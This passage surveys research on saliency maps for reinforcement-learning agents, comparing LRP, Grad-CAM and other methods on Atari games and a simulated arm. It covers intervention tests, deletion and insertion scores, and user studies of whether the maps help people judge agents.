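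For ATOMs, Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf averaged relevance over an object's non-zero pixels, whereas the later study's profile adds it up, so the two can rank small objects differently. If a ball of 10 pixels has a total relevance of 2 and a paddle of 40 pixels has 4, the sum ranks the paddle higher, but the average ranks the ball higher, at 0.2 to the paddle's 0.1. The two studies' figures are therefore not comparable, although the agents played the same games.

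A second measure in ATOMs records which combination of objects each hidden unit responds to. An object counts if its average relevance on the unit's map is more than a quarter of the highest average for any object. In trained agents, most combinations consisted of balls alone or balls with one of the paddles. This is the closest either study comes to measuring relations between objects, such as the distance from ball to paddle, though a unit may respond to both objects without computing that distance.

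### Four algorithms on the same games

Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with each of four algorithms (A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN) on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. Early in training on Breakout, the share of attribution on the bricks and score display fell and the share on the ball and paddle rose under all four algorithms, before the agents scored noticeably better. Lapuschkin and colleagues had found that relevance also settled on the ball and paddle early in the training of DQN agents, so this early shift does not seem to be specific to one algorithm.

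The bricks' share then climbed back to about 60% in the value-based agents, DQN and QR-DQN, but stayed at about 20% in A2C and PPO. In DQN, the rise came early, as its score levelled off at about 200 points, half of what the other three agents reached.

To find out whether the bricks' share had consequences for play, Beylier and colleagues changed the bricks' colour and measured the relative change in score,

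Δr = (score with the change − normal score) / normal score

A fall from 400 points to 20, for example, gives −0.95. They tested every agent after each million training steps, with ten games per condition. During training, Δr approached −1 for DQN, as it did for the QR-DQN agents described earlier, and stayed near 0 for PPO, as it did for A2C. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels. No algorithm's score changed measurably.

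This is much better evidence than a heatmap alone. The control rules out the explanation that value-based agents fail after any change of that size, and the repeated tests connect the maps to behaviour during training as well as at the end. The result also partly answers the worry about the target output. If the new colour had raised or lowered all the Q-values equally, the agents would have chosen the same actions as before. Their play collapsed, so the colour must have changed some Q-values more than others.

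Beylier and colleagues did not recolour anything that had a large share in the A2C and PPO agents, so the result doesn't show whether those agents tolerate new colours in general or only new bricks. A network can also fail on recoloured bricks even if it never used their original pattern to choose moves, because the new brightness could produce activations that did not occur in training. Comparing agents trained with the same algorithm would be more informative. If the DQN agents with the highest brick shares also lost the most points, differences between the algorithms could not be the cause.

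### How different the profiles are

Beylier and colleagues also tested whether the final profiles differed between algorithms in all four games. Their method, analysis of similarities (ANOSIM), starts from the distance between each pair of profiles. Forty agents form 780 pairs, 180 of which share an algorithm. ANOSIM ranks the distances from smallest to largest and calculates

R = (mean rank between groups − mean rank within groups) / 390

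R is 1 if every pair from different algorithms is further apart than every pair from the same algorithm, and about 0 if the algorithm makes no difference.

| Game | R | p |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Space Invaders | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Breakout | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.93 | 0.01 |

The four p-values are identical because each is 0.01, the lowest value the test could give. The test shuffled the algorithm labels 99 times and counted how often the shuffled data gave an R at least as large as the real one. The p-value is that count plus 1, divided by 100. The count was zero for all four results, so more shuffles would probably have given smaller p-values.

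R is more informative, but it measures how consistently the groups differ, not by how much. If all DQN agents had a ball share of 30% to 31% and all PPO agents 33% to 34%, R could be close to 1 even though the difference would have little practical importance. In Breakout, the difference is also large, with a gap of about 40 percentage points in the bricks' share.

The four algorithms were run with different settings. PPO had a discount factor of 0.98 and the other three had 0.99, and the learning rates differed too. Guo and colleagues found in Breakout that the discount factor alone can change an agent's maps, though they used much more extreme values. The comparison therefore shows that these four combinations of algorithm and settings lead to different profiles, but it doesn't identify which part is responsible.

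### The size of the replay memory

The revised study examines one possible explanation, the replay memory, which DQN and QR-DQN learn from but A2C and PPO do not. Beylier and colleagues suspected that repeated training on rare but informative events, such as particular arrangements of bricks, raises the bricks' share. They trained three agents per setting, with memories of 100, 1,000, 100,000 (the size used in the main experiments) and 1 million steps.

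The bricks' share reached about 60% with the two larger memories, compared with about 25% with small ones. DQN agents with small memories also coped better with recoloured bricks, while their normal scores were similar. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so something besides the memory must contribute to its dependence on the bricks.

This comparison avoids several problems of the previous one because the network, the learning rule and the meaning of the outputs all stay the same. Its result agrees in direction with the experiment by Lapuschkin and colleagues, in which DQN agents with larger memories ended with more relevance on the Breakout tunnel. It does not establish that the bricks' share causes the fragility, since memory size could affect each separately. The size of the effect is also uncertain, with only three agents per setting.

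### Rewards and the second ball in Pong

Beylier and colleagues studied the effect of rewards using the three versions of Pong they had programmed for the 2024 study. In each, the agent gains a point when the main ball gets past the opponent and loses one when it gets past the agent. Two versions add a second ball.

| Version | Second ball's path | Reward for the second ball | Ball with the larger share |
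|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | no second ball | none | main ball |
| Distractor | bounces off both paddles | none | main ball |
| Dual | bounces off the agent's paddle, passes through the opponent's | +1 for a hit, −1 for a miss | second ball |

The 50 A2C agents trained on each version had similar profiles. Between the distractor and dual versions, R was 0.97, again with p = 0.01. But as the table shows, these versions differ in the second ball's path as well as its reward, so the difference in shares may not be due to the reward alone. A fourth version, with the dual version's movement but no reward for the second ball, would separate the effects of path and reward.

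*Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) controls this factor better. It compared three driving agents with the same architecture and training data but different rewards. Agents rewarded for navigation gave up to 4.7 times more attention to the planned route than an agent without that incentive. Attention here means weights computed by a module inside the network, so the result supports the idea that rewards shape what an agent processes, but it is not evidence about LRP.

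The behavioural test in Pong makes the agent choose between two balls that reach its side at the same moment, too far apart for its paddle to hit both. Over 100 such trials, 20 agents from each version mostly played the ball with the larger share of the relevance. Agents trained with the distractor sometimes hit the second ball, which still had some relevance on their maps.

Beylier and colleagues interpret this as attention misallocated to an irrelevant object, but the agents may instead have had trouble telling the balls apart. One ball is nearly white and the other yellow, but preprocessing turns the frames grey, and the usual conversion formula gives the balls similar brightness, about 236 and 226 out of 255. In the distractor version the balls also bounce the same way, and the clearest difference may be that the opponent's paddle always stays level with the main ball. An agent that chases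 the wrong ball by mistake would produce the same results as one that has learned to value it.

The grey conversion also weakens a control in which Beylier and colleagues swapped the balls' colours and trained 20 new agents per version. They found the same pattern of shares and concluded that the agents' choices reflected learned relevance rather than simple visual cues. But after the conversion to grey, the swap changed each ball's brightness by only about 4% of the scale. The new agents could also have learned to use the new colours, because they trained with them from the start. Swapping the colours after training would have tested whether the agents relied on them.

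The comparison is also limited because the reward could explain both the share and the behaviour. A reward for hitting the second ball teaches agents to hit it, whatever the maps show. If agents from the same version favoured different balls, and their maps predicted which ball each one favoured, the maps would provide information that the rules of the game do not already imply.

### A prediction about the score display

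A test in the 2024 study comes closer to this. The displayed scores had a larger role in the ATOMs results for the dual version than for the other two, so Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf checked whether the scores affected which ball an agent played. They gave all 50 dual-version agents the same 100 trials under every combination of displayed scores, from 0 to 20 for the opponent and 0 to 40 for the agent, for a total of 861 combinations and 86,100 trials per agent.

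The display influenced which ball the agents played, but its effect varied between agents. The game ends at 41 points, and one group mostly played the main ball until its own score approached 40, then switched to the second ball. For another group, the preferred ball depended on whether the opponent's score was below or above 10.

Few people would have guessed from watching ordinary games that the score display affected which of two balls the agents chose. The map suggested an experiment, and changing only the display confirmed that the agents used it. The results are standardised for each agent, so they don't show how strong the effect was. An agent that switched balls in 5% of trials could show the same pattern as one that switched in 50%. The researchers also did not run the test on agents trained with the distractor, whose displays had smaller shares. If the display had influenced those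 agents just as much, the difference in shares would not have predicted a difference in the display's influence.

### The order of learning

In all three versions of Pong, the displayed scores had the largest share early in training. The balls came next, then the opponent's paddle and finally the agent's own. The agent's scores improved when its own paddle's share rose.

A plausible explanation for the last step is that an agent gains little from knowing where its paddle is until it can control the paddle. The early prominence of the score display is harder to interpret, because object shares already differ before training. In the 2024 study, the researchers marked the periods of rapid improvement by hand, so claims about what coincided with them are approximate.

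A later experiment gives better evidence that the paddle's share is connected to the demands of the game. When Beylier and colleagues made the ball faster but left the paddles' speed unchanged, the share of the agent's paddle rose above that of the opponent's. Learning took about 4 million steps instead of 3 million. A faster ball leaves less room for error, so the paddle's position matters more. The objects looked the same at both speeds, which rules out their size as the cause.

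Changing sizes gives a less clear result. With a double-sized ball, agents learned in about 2 million steps. The paddles' shares of relevance fell during training, but in the normal game they rose slightly. Beylier and colleagues suggest that these agents relied more on tracking the ball, but acknowledge that they cannot fully separate a change of strategy from the effect of size on LRP. Each condition had three agents.

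### Buttons that move

The third set of experiments uses PPO agents that control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. The agents receive camera images and proprioception, the body's information about its own joints and muscles. Because these inputs can be negative, Beylier and colleagues use the α2β1 rule above the first layer.

In one task, the agent reaches for a joystick and parks a remote-controlled car. The share of proprioception rose while the agent was learning to reach the joystick, and the share of vision rose once rewards depended on parking. In another task, a screen shows a colour and the agent must press the matching one of four buttons within four seconds. The share of vision grew during training on this task, but proprioception kept the larger share.

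Since the buttons never moved, an agent could learn where they were and press them without looking. Beylier and colleagues tested this by training ten new agents with buttons that shifted at random by 10 cm. After 50 million steps, the buttons had a larger share in these agents than in ten trained with fixed buttons (p = 0.009).

The difference is consistent with their explanation, but the agents with moving buttons had hardly learned the task. They scored −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for the others. The larger share for the buttons might therefore reflect an early stage of learning. Comparing the two groups at checkpoints with equal scores would help, if their scores overlap. A more direct test, which needs no heatmap, is to move the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones. If the agent presses the empty spot where a button used to be, it has memorised the position.

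### Other saliency methods

Beylier and colleagues repeated the main measurements with gradient, SmoothGrad and perturbation maps, using five agents per algorithm for the Atari games.

| Result with LRP | Result with the other methods |
|---|---|
| DQN and QR-DQN put a large share on the bricks | Same with all three, but SmoothGrad also raised the bricks' share in A2C and PPO |
| Final profiles differ between algorithms | Same in Breakout and Space Invaders |
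| Agents in each Pong version favour a particular ball | Same with all three, but less distinct |
| Moving buttons have a larger share than fixed ones | Tested with gradients only: larger on average, but inconclusive |

The shares changed similarly over training, but their absolute levels depended on the method. Claims about when a share rises or falls are therefore safer than claims that an agent gives an object a certain percentage of its attention. The agreement on the bricks is especially useful because the alternative methods start from the hidden layer rather than the output. In A2C and PPO, that layer also feeds the critic, so it must carry information about the state value. The bricks' share still stayed low in that layer with two of the three methods, which suggests that the gap between the algorithms is not merely due to explaining Q-values in one case and logits in the other.

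For the buttons, Beylier and colleagues report only that the gradient test gave a p-value above 0.01. LRP gave 0.009, just below that threshold, so the two methods may disagree slightly or greatly. Until someone reports the gradient test's exact p-value, the finding depends on LRP.

Beylier and colleagues see LRP's stronger concentration on the objects in Pong as confirming their choice of method. This concentration makes the maps easier to read and more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful to what the network uses. If a network does use the background, the more diffuse maps from other methods may be more faithful. The object shares for those methods also describe less than 40% of what their maps contain.

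Agreement between the methods does not rule out mistakes they share, such as an important object missing from the list of labels. In Breakout, the labelled objects were the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the agent's score. If an agent came to rely on the number of remaining lives or the gap in a tunnel, its profile would have no entry for either.

The replication did not include Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM maps are so coarse that several nearby objects can affect the same cell, so dividing a map into shares for each object would largely measure how close the objects are to one another. The replication therefore does not directly support studies that use Grad-CAM to follow training, such as Pandev's.

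### Brightness as a hidden variable

The collapse of some Breakout agents after a change of colour raises the question of how much an agent's learning depends on the brightness of what it sees. Selder, Beylier and colleagues (2026) studied this without saliency maps in *Visual Bias in Simulated Users*. They trained PPO agents to move a simulated arm to point at a target or follow a moving one, in 247 configurations that differed in the brightness of the background, the task objects (the target and the arm) and sometimes a distracting object. They then tested the agents with brightness values not used in training.

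Agents trained with black objects on a black background performed best in their own setting but were the least robust. In pointing, their success collapsed after even a slight change in brightness. Selder and colleagues suggest that these agents learned a shortcut, treating every pixel above zero as part of an object. This shortcut fails as soon as the background turns grey. The renderer presumably left some of the objects' pixels above zero, since the agents could not otherwise have seen the target.

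Agents performed better with new brightness values that kept the brightness order they had learned, such as objects darker than the background. When a motionless distractor had the same shape as the target, performance fell as the two became closer in brightness. If the distractor moved, its brightness had little effect. Most configurations had only one training run, because the researchers found little variation between three runs in their first experiments. Small differences between configurations are therefore unreliable, but the broad patterns appear across many of them.

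An LRP map could easily miss the suspected shortcut, because the relevance of a black pixel depends on the LRP rule used in the first layer and would not show whether the agent relied on the pixel being black.

Brightness alone cannot explain the Breakout result, since all four algorithms trained on the same mostly black screen and only two of them failed. But the findings on order suggest refining that experiment by recolouring the bricks in two ways, one that preserves whether they are brighter or darker than the ball and one that reverses it. If DQN agents failed only after the reversal, they would depend on the relative brightness of bricks and ball, which a 60% share for the bricks does not reveal.

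## Changing the input to test what a map suggests

If a saliency map correctly attributes an agent's move to the ball, changing the ball should affect the network's output, and changing something the map doesn't highlight should not. An experimenter can test both predictions without knowing how the network works, but each result has more than one explanation.

| Changed object | Output | Simplest explanation | Alternative |
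|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | Changes | The network uses the object | The edit made the frame so strange that the output changed anyway |
| Marked | Stays the same | The map is wrong | Another object carries the same information |
| Unmarked | Changes | The map missed the object | The edit made the frame strange |
| Unmarked | Stays the same | The network ignores the object | Another object carries the same information |

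The test also has to measure the output that the map explains. If a map of Q(right) highlights the bricks, it suggests only that removing them will change Q(right), not that the agent will stop moving right. A map of Q(right) − Q(left) concerns the choice between the two actions, but a small change in that difference may not reverse the choice.

### Editing pixels and editing the game

A pixel edit alters a frame after the game has drawn it. If the experimenter paints over the ball, the agent can't see it, but the ball keeps moving and the agent can still lose a life by missing it. An edit to the game state changes a variable inside the program, such as the ball's position, and the game then draws the new frame.

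In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen distinguish three kinds of edit. A distortion changes only the pixels. A semantics-preserving edit changes the game state but keeps the concept under study, such as mirroring a Breakout wall while leaving the tunnel intact. A "fat-hand" edit changes other relevant features besides the intended one. For example, moving the player also changes its distance from every enemy, so any of those distances could explain a new action.

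Perturbation maps are themselves made by editing pixels, usually by distorting them. Atrey and colleagues argue that such edits are a poor basis for claims about concepts like "aiming at a tunnel", because the game would not draw the edited frames.

### Forty-six claims and three tests

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers that cited one of four types of saliency map for agents. Eleven used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. All 46 claims treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

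Two of the three tests changed the game's objects. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet next to the path. The agent did not eat it and repeated the moves it had made in training. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. To test the third claim, Rupprecht and colleagues watched more games of Seaquest and confirmed that their agent mostly died from lack of oxygen.

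Greydanus and colleagues, for example, did not test their claim that their Pong agent paid attention to little besides its own paddle. They could have tested it by moving the ball in all the recent frames and checking whether the agent still moved its paddle to the same place. Some claims are too vague to test, such as the statement that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour should result. They applied this format to three claims of their own, using an A2C agent with the standard network for each game. They ran the games in Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter edit the game state. For each claim, they made gradient maps, Greydanus and colleagues' blur maps, and object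 maps, which measure the effect of painting over a whole object.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

The first claim was that the Breakout agent had learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and aim the ball at it. Atrey and colleagues shifted the wall and its tunnel sideways and expected the highlight on the tunnel to stay about as strong, but the highlight weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right of the screen, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but this did not restore the original pattern.

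The researchers conclude that the highlight depends heavily on the tunnel's location, so it is not evidence that the agent has a general concept of a tunnel. The maps could still be faithful, because the standard network can respond differently to the same object in different places. An agent that has always dug on one side may have learned nothing about tunnels on the other, and a faithful map would then change when the tunnel moved. The experiment also measured only the highlight. Testing the claim about aiming would have required recording where the agent sent the ball.

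### The score and the enemies in Amidar

In Amidar, the player walks along the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often highlighted as strongly as the player's own figure, which led to the second claim, that the agent used the score as a guide to its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 time steps.
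- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

The researchers repeated each change 50 times and followed the first 1,000 time steps. The agent collected different amounts of reward under each change, usually because it died early, but the strength of the highlight on the score hardly changed. For the object maps, the change in the highlight correlated with the change in reward at only 0.04 to 0.27. The main text calls all but one of these correlations insignificant, but the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The correlations are weak either way, so the discrepancy matters little for the conclusion that the highlight did not track how well the agent played.

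Changing the score disrupted the agent's play, so the agent probably did use the score display, as the highlight suggested. A faithful map might also show a steady highlight if the network uses the score in every frame, whatever the number. But the claim was mainly about what the agent did with the number, which the map could not show.

The third claim was that the agent had learned to notice nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first compared each enemy's distance from the player with how strongly it was highlighted over 1,000 frames, then moved the highlighted enemies closer or further away. They report no correlation in the unmodified frames and no effect from moving the enemies.

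Their appendix is less clear-cut. In the ordinary frames, the blur maps highlighted all five enemies somewhat more when they were near, with correlations with distance from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, most of these correlations fell close to zero, and none was stronger than about 0.13 in either direction. This supports using interventions more strongly than finding no correlation in the ordinary frames would have, because someone who only watched the game could have mistaken the weak association for an effect of distance. The gradient results for the moved enemies are doubtful because the appendix gives a correlation of 0 and a p-value of 0 for every enemy, a combination that an ordinary regression cannot produce.

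### What carries over to Grad-CAM and LRP

Based on these cases, Atrey and colleagues call saliency maps "an exploratory tool" rather than an explanatory one. Researchers can use a map to decide what to test, but it cannot establish why the agent acted.

They did not test Grad-CAM or LRP, so their measurements don't show how either method would respond to a moved tunnel or an altered score. The argument about interpretation applies to both methods, because a Grad-CAM or LRP map also marks locations without showing what the agent has learned about them. A contrastive LRP map might have followed the Amidar agent's behaviour more closely than an object map did, but nobody has run that comparison.

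The procedure Atrey and colleagues recommend also works with either Grad-CAM or LRP. Beylier and colleagues used LRP maps this way when they found that the Breakout bricks had a large share of the relevance and then recoloured them.

### Deletion and insertion scores

Testing one claim at a time is slow, and the result can depend on which claim the researcher picks. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two automatic scores for image classifiers. For the deletion score, a program removes pixels from most to least important on the map and records the target output after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and a low score is good because removing what the network relies on should make the output fall early. For the insertion score, which Huber, Limmer and André used on Atari agents, the program restores pixels in the same order, and a high score is good.

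Suppose a Breakout agent moves right with probability 0.25 on a blank frame. Adding the ball raises this by 0.40, the paddle by 0.20 and the bricks by 0.05, giving 0.90 for the full frame. Map A ranks the ball first, then the paddle, then the bricks. Map B ranks them in reverse.

| Regions removed or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, deletion | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
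| Map B, deletion | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Map A, insertion | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Map B, insertion | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

Map A does better on both scores. The two scores have to agree in this example because each region adds the same amount whatever else is visible, which is rarely true of a real network. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) notes that deletion starts close to the original image and insertion starts far from it, and reports that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion. A coarse Grad-CAM map may therefore have an advantage on insertion, and a finely detailed LRP map on deletion.

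Petsiuk and colleagues wanted scores that do not depend on human judgement. If a classifier recognises a car by the road beneath it, a test that scores maps by how well they highlight the car will give the correct map a low score. *Poly-CAM* (2022) uses both scores but still calls visual inspection the "golden standard" for comparing methods, so its comparison again depends partly on how plausible the maps look to people.

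### Grad-CAM and LRP in a master's thesis

In his master's thesis, *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Helmboldt (2022) applied deletion to whole games of Breakout. He trained two double-DQN agents, a weak one that scored 38 and a strong one that scored 380. At every time step, the program made a saliency map, blacked out a set percentage of the pixels, starting with the most salient, and let the agent choose its move from the rest of the image. He tried percentages from 0 to 10 and looked for the lowest one at which the agent's score fell below 5% of normal.

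| Method | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Plain gradient | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Grad-CAM multiplied by plain gradient | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| LIME, first way of dividing the frame | never | 1.4% |
| LIME, second way of dividing the frame | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Grad-CAM | never | 2.7% |
| SmoothGrad | never | never |

LRP did best for both agents. In an 84 × 84 frame, 0.5% is about 35 pixels, and with the strong agent those pixels covered the whole ball and part of the paddle. An agent can't return a ball it can't see, so the result is good evidence that LRP located something essential. But a program that always marked the ball, without using the network, would probably have done about as well. The thesis includes neither this baseline nor a random map.

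Grad-CAM may have done poorly for several reasons. Each cell of a 7 × 7 map covers about 2% of the enlarged frame, so the method can't single out a ball. For the weak agent, the deleted pixels always formed a strip along the top of the frame.

The implementation may also be at fault. Helmboldt's pseudocode takes the gradient of a loss that compares the Q-values with a copy in which all but the highest are zero, rather than the gradient of the highest Q-value itself. If this loss was a squared error, the highest Q-value canceled out, and the map explained the three actions the agent did not choose. His pseudocode for SmoothGrad, the only method that failed with both agents, uses a similar loss.

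Each percentage was also tested in only one game, and the weak agent's results varied widely, sometimes reaching twice its normal score. With LRP, its score first fell below the 5% line during a brief dip, then rose again to as much as 35% of normal. The strong agent's LRP curve was smooth, so that result is more reliable. However, Helmboldt used the ε rule with a tiny ε and treated every input pixel as 1 in the first layer, so his result is not evidence for the α1β0 maps in the checkpoint studies of Lapuschkin and colleagues or Beylier and colleagues.

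RISE and LIME mostly marked bricks. Blacking out the marked bricks ruined the agents' play even though the ball and paddle stayed visible. Helmboldt infers that the agents used the bricks as points of reference, and that people should not expect an agent to rely on the same things as a human player. This may be right, but the agents could also have played badly because a wall with patches missing was unfamiliar to them.

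### Frames the network never saw

A network learns from frames that the game produces. If an experimenter blanks out part of a frame, the network's output may fall because that part was important or because the altered frame is unlike any it was trained on. This objection applies to every deletion score, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) traces it to two papers from 2017.

In Breakout, blacking out the ball leaves a realistic frame, because the background is black and the ball is sometimes absent. Blacking out parts of the wall is less realistic unless the holes match whole bricks. Two methods can therefore get different scores because one marks objects that are easier to erase cleanly. Erasing the ball from only some frames, as happened with Helmboldt's plain gradient maps, also makes it flicker, which an agent would never see in a normal game.

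One response is to replace pixels with something less disruptive. Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred image because sharp edges can mislead the classifier. An oval patch on a plain canvas, for instance, may look like a balloon. For deletion they keep a constant colour, since a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred area from its surroundings. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), which adapts both scores to agents, uses a separate reference value for each environment. Huber and colleagues showed in their insertion tests that the choice of replacement matters a great deal.

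Another reply is to retrain. In Remove and Retrain (ROAR), the experimenter deletes the highest-scoring pixels from all the training images, trains a new network on them and measures how far its accuracy falls. Edited images are no longer unfamiliar to this network, because it was trained on them. But *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) notes that the retrained network is not the one the maps were meant to explain. This is a serious problem for work on checkpoints, which studies one particular set of weights.

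Retraining can also leak information. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) explains that if the removed pixels are all set to one fixed value, a new network can learn from the shape of the hole. In a game with a grey background, a black hole shaped like a ball would still show where the ball was. A variant called Remove and Debias (ROAD) therefore fills the hole with noisy interpolation from the surrounding pixels.

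Editing the game state avoids holes and half-erased objects, but it can still produce a frame unlike any the agent has seen. In the Amidar experiment, the agent could never have seen a score of 0 with a nearly completed board during training. This unfamiliar combination might have hurt its play even if it made little use of the score in normal games.

Checkpoints also differ in how familiar the policy is with the game's frames, so an unusual edit could disturb a late checkpoint more than an early one. If painting over the ball does more damage at step 10 million than at step 1 million, the experimenter needs to make a control edit of similar size elsewhere on the screen at both checkpoints.

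### A console with known wiring

All these tests are indirect, because nobody knows the true reasons for a trained network's output. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari 2600 console as a program that gradients can pass through. Its memory and screen matched those of a reference emulator exactly in all 64 games they tried. Because every part of the console is known, they can compare an attribution with the actual mechanism.

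In a demonstration with Space Invaders, the plain gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick was exactly zero, although the joystick moves the cannon. The gradient vanished because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole-number index. Replacing that step with a smooth approximation put the entire gradient on the cannon. Policy networks have no such index, but a hidden unit switched off by its ReLU also passes back no gradient, even if a larger change to the frame would switch it on. A gradient-based map can therefore be blank in an area that affects the policy's output.

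Maier and colleagues state that their system is not yet a benchmark and that they did not study a learned agent. The system provides a known answer for the console, but not for the policy network that plays on it.

### Two cues with the same information

Removal tests can also fail when the map is right. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can read the ball's height from either one. Suppose an early checkpoint uses only the ball, while a later checkpoint can use either the ball or the paddle, whichever is visible. The table gives the probability of the correct move.

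| Visible objects | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and opponent's paddle | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ball only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Opponent's paddle only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Erasing the ball causes a drop of 0.4 for the early agent and no drop for the later one. The later agent still uses the ball but can now get the same information from a second object, so a deletion test would wrongly suggest that it had stopped using the ball. A map that marked the ball at both checkpoints would be correct, but only erasing both objects together would show this.

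Neighbouring pixels are redundant in the same way. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a retraining test on small photographs. For three methods, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM did much better, and the paper suggests this was because its maps are smooth. Smoothing another method's maps brought its results close to Grad-CAM's. Deleting pixels according to a smooth map removes a whole region at once, whereas scattered deletions leave enough pixels to recognise the object.

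*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a case like the Pong example in real agents. PPO agents trained with the standard network for 20 million frames scored well, and their saliency maps suggested sensible reasons for their moves. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible while it kept playing, the Pong agent failed even to catch the ball. It had apparently learned to position its paddle by watching the opponent's.

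A court without a visible opponent is also unfamiliar to the agent, which could explain part of the failure. Delfosse and colleagues used a second version of Pong better suited to this question, in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. Every object looks normal, but the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the ball is. An agent that relies on the ball should play as before, while one that relies on the paddle should go to the wrong place. Running this test at successive checkpoints would show when an agent came to depend on one cue more than the other, which erasing the cues one at a time could miss.

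## What people conclude from the maps

Anyone who trusted the sensible-looking maps of Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agents would have misjudged the agents. User studies test whether people understand an agent better with a map than without one, and their results can differ from those of faithfulness tests. For example, a program that always circled the ball in Breakout, without using the network at all, might help a newcomer predict where the paddle will go, while a faithful map might help nobody if the network relies on scattered bits of the wall.

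### A planted cue in Breakout

By 2017, Greydanus and colleagues had trained agents to imitate a strong expert agent in Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout, with a few "hint pixels" added to the top of every frame. For some agents, these pixels encoded the expert's most probable move, so the agents could copy it and ignore the game. For the control agents, the pixels had random values. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. But the blur maps differed clearly in all three games, with the hint pixels standing out for the agents that had received real hints.

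In a 2017 workshop version, Greydanus and colleagues say that they also wanted to check whether the maps reflect what the agents use. The result is good evidence that blur maps can find a cue of this kind, because the researchers had strong reasons to expect one group of agents to use it and the other to ignore it. They did not measure how much the agents relied on the hints, which they could have done by scrambling the pixels during a game. The cue was also unusually easy to find, because it showed the right move in every frame. When an agent discovers a shortcut for itself, such as following the opponent's paddle in Pong, other objects may carry the same information.

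In the user study, 31 students at Oregon State University watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, then watched the same videos with maps. After each pair of videos, they answered multiple-choice questions, including one about which agent had the more robust strategy. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent judged more robust | Videos alone | Videos with maps |
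|---|---|---|
| Agent with real hints | 15 (48.4%) | 8 (25.8%) |
| Control agent | 11 (35.5%) | 18 (58.1%) |
| Can't tell | 5 (16.1%) | 5 (16.1%) |

Seven more students chose the control agent after seeing the maps. The strength of this evidence depends on how many students switched in each direction, which can't be determined from the totals. If seven switched to the control agent and none switched away, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result less than 2% of the time. If twelve switched to it and five switched away, the figure would be about 14%. No group watched the plain videos twice, so some students may have changed their answers because they had a second look. But in their written comments, students generally said they had switched because the other agent attended mainly to "the green dots", which is evidence that the maps caused the change.

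The students also said what they thought each agent mainly used. For the agent with real hints, 21 named the ball after watching the plain videos, and 21 named the hint pixels after watching the videos with maps. At least three of those who named the hint pixels still did not choose the control agent as more robust, so they had read the map correctly without drawing the intended conclusion. For the control agent, the number who named the ball fell from 13 to 10. Greydanus and colleagues suggest this was because its maps also highlighted the paddle and the bricks.

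### LRP maps in video summaries

Huber and colleagues (2021) tested LRP maps on people who had to judge three DQN agents playing Ms. Pac-Man. All three agents had the standard network and trained for 5 million steps, but with different rewards. The "regular" agent had the game's usual reward. The "power pill" agent earned a reward only for eating power pills, which make the ghosts edible for a while. The "fear-ghosts" agent had the usual reward plus a penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

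The researchers recruited 133 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and divided them into four groups of 33 or 34. Everyone watched short video summaries of the agents, with the score hidden. Each summary showed five moments from a recording of 10,000 steps, with ten steps of play before and after each. Two groups saw moments picked at random, and the other two saw moments picked by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that looks for moments that differ from one another and in which the best action's Q-value is well above the second-best. In each pair, one group also saw an LRP map overlaid on the game in green.

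In the first task, participants described each agent's strategy in their own words and selected up to three of six objects, such as ghosts or power pills, as the most important to it. In the second, they compared the agents in pairs and chose which one they would want to play on their behalf, with a bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer. Huber and colleagues excluded five people from the analysis of the first task and eleven from the second because they had not watched the videos attentively enough.

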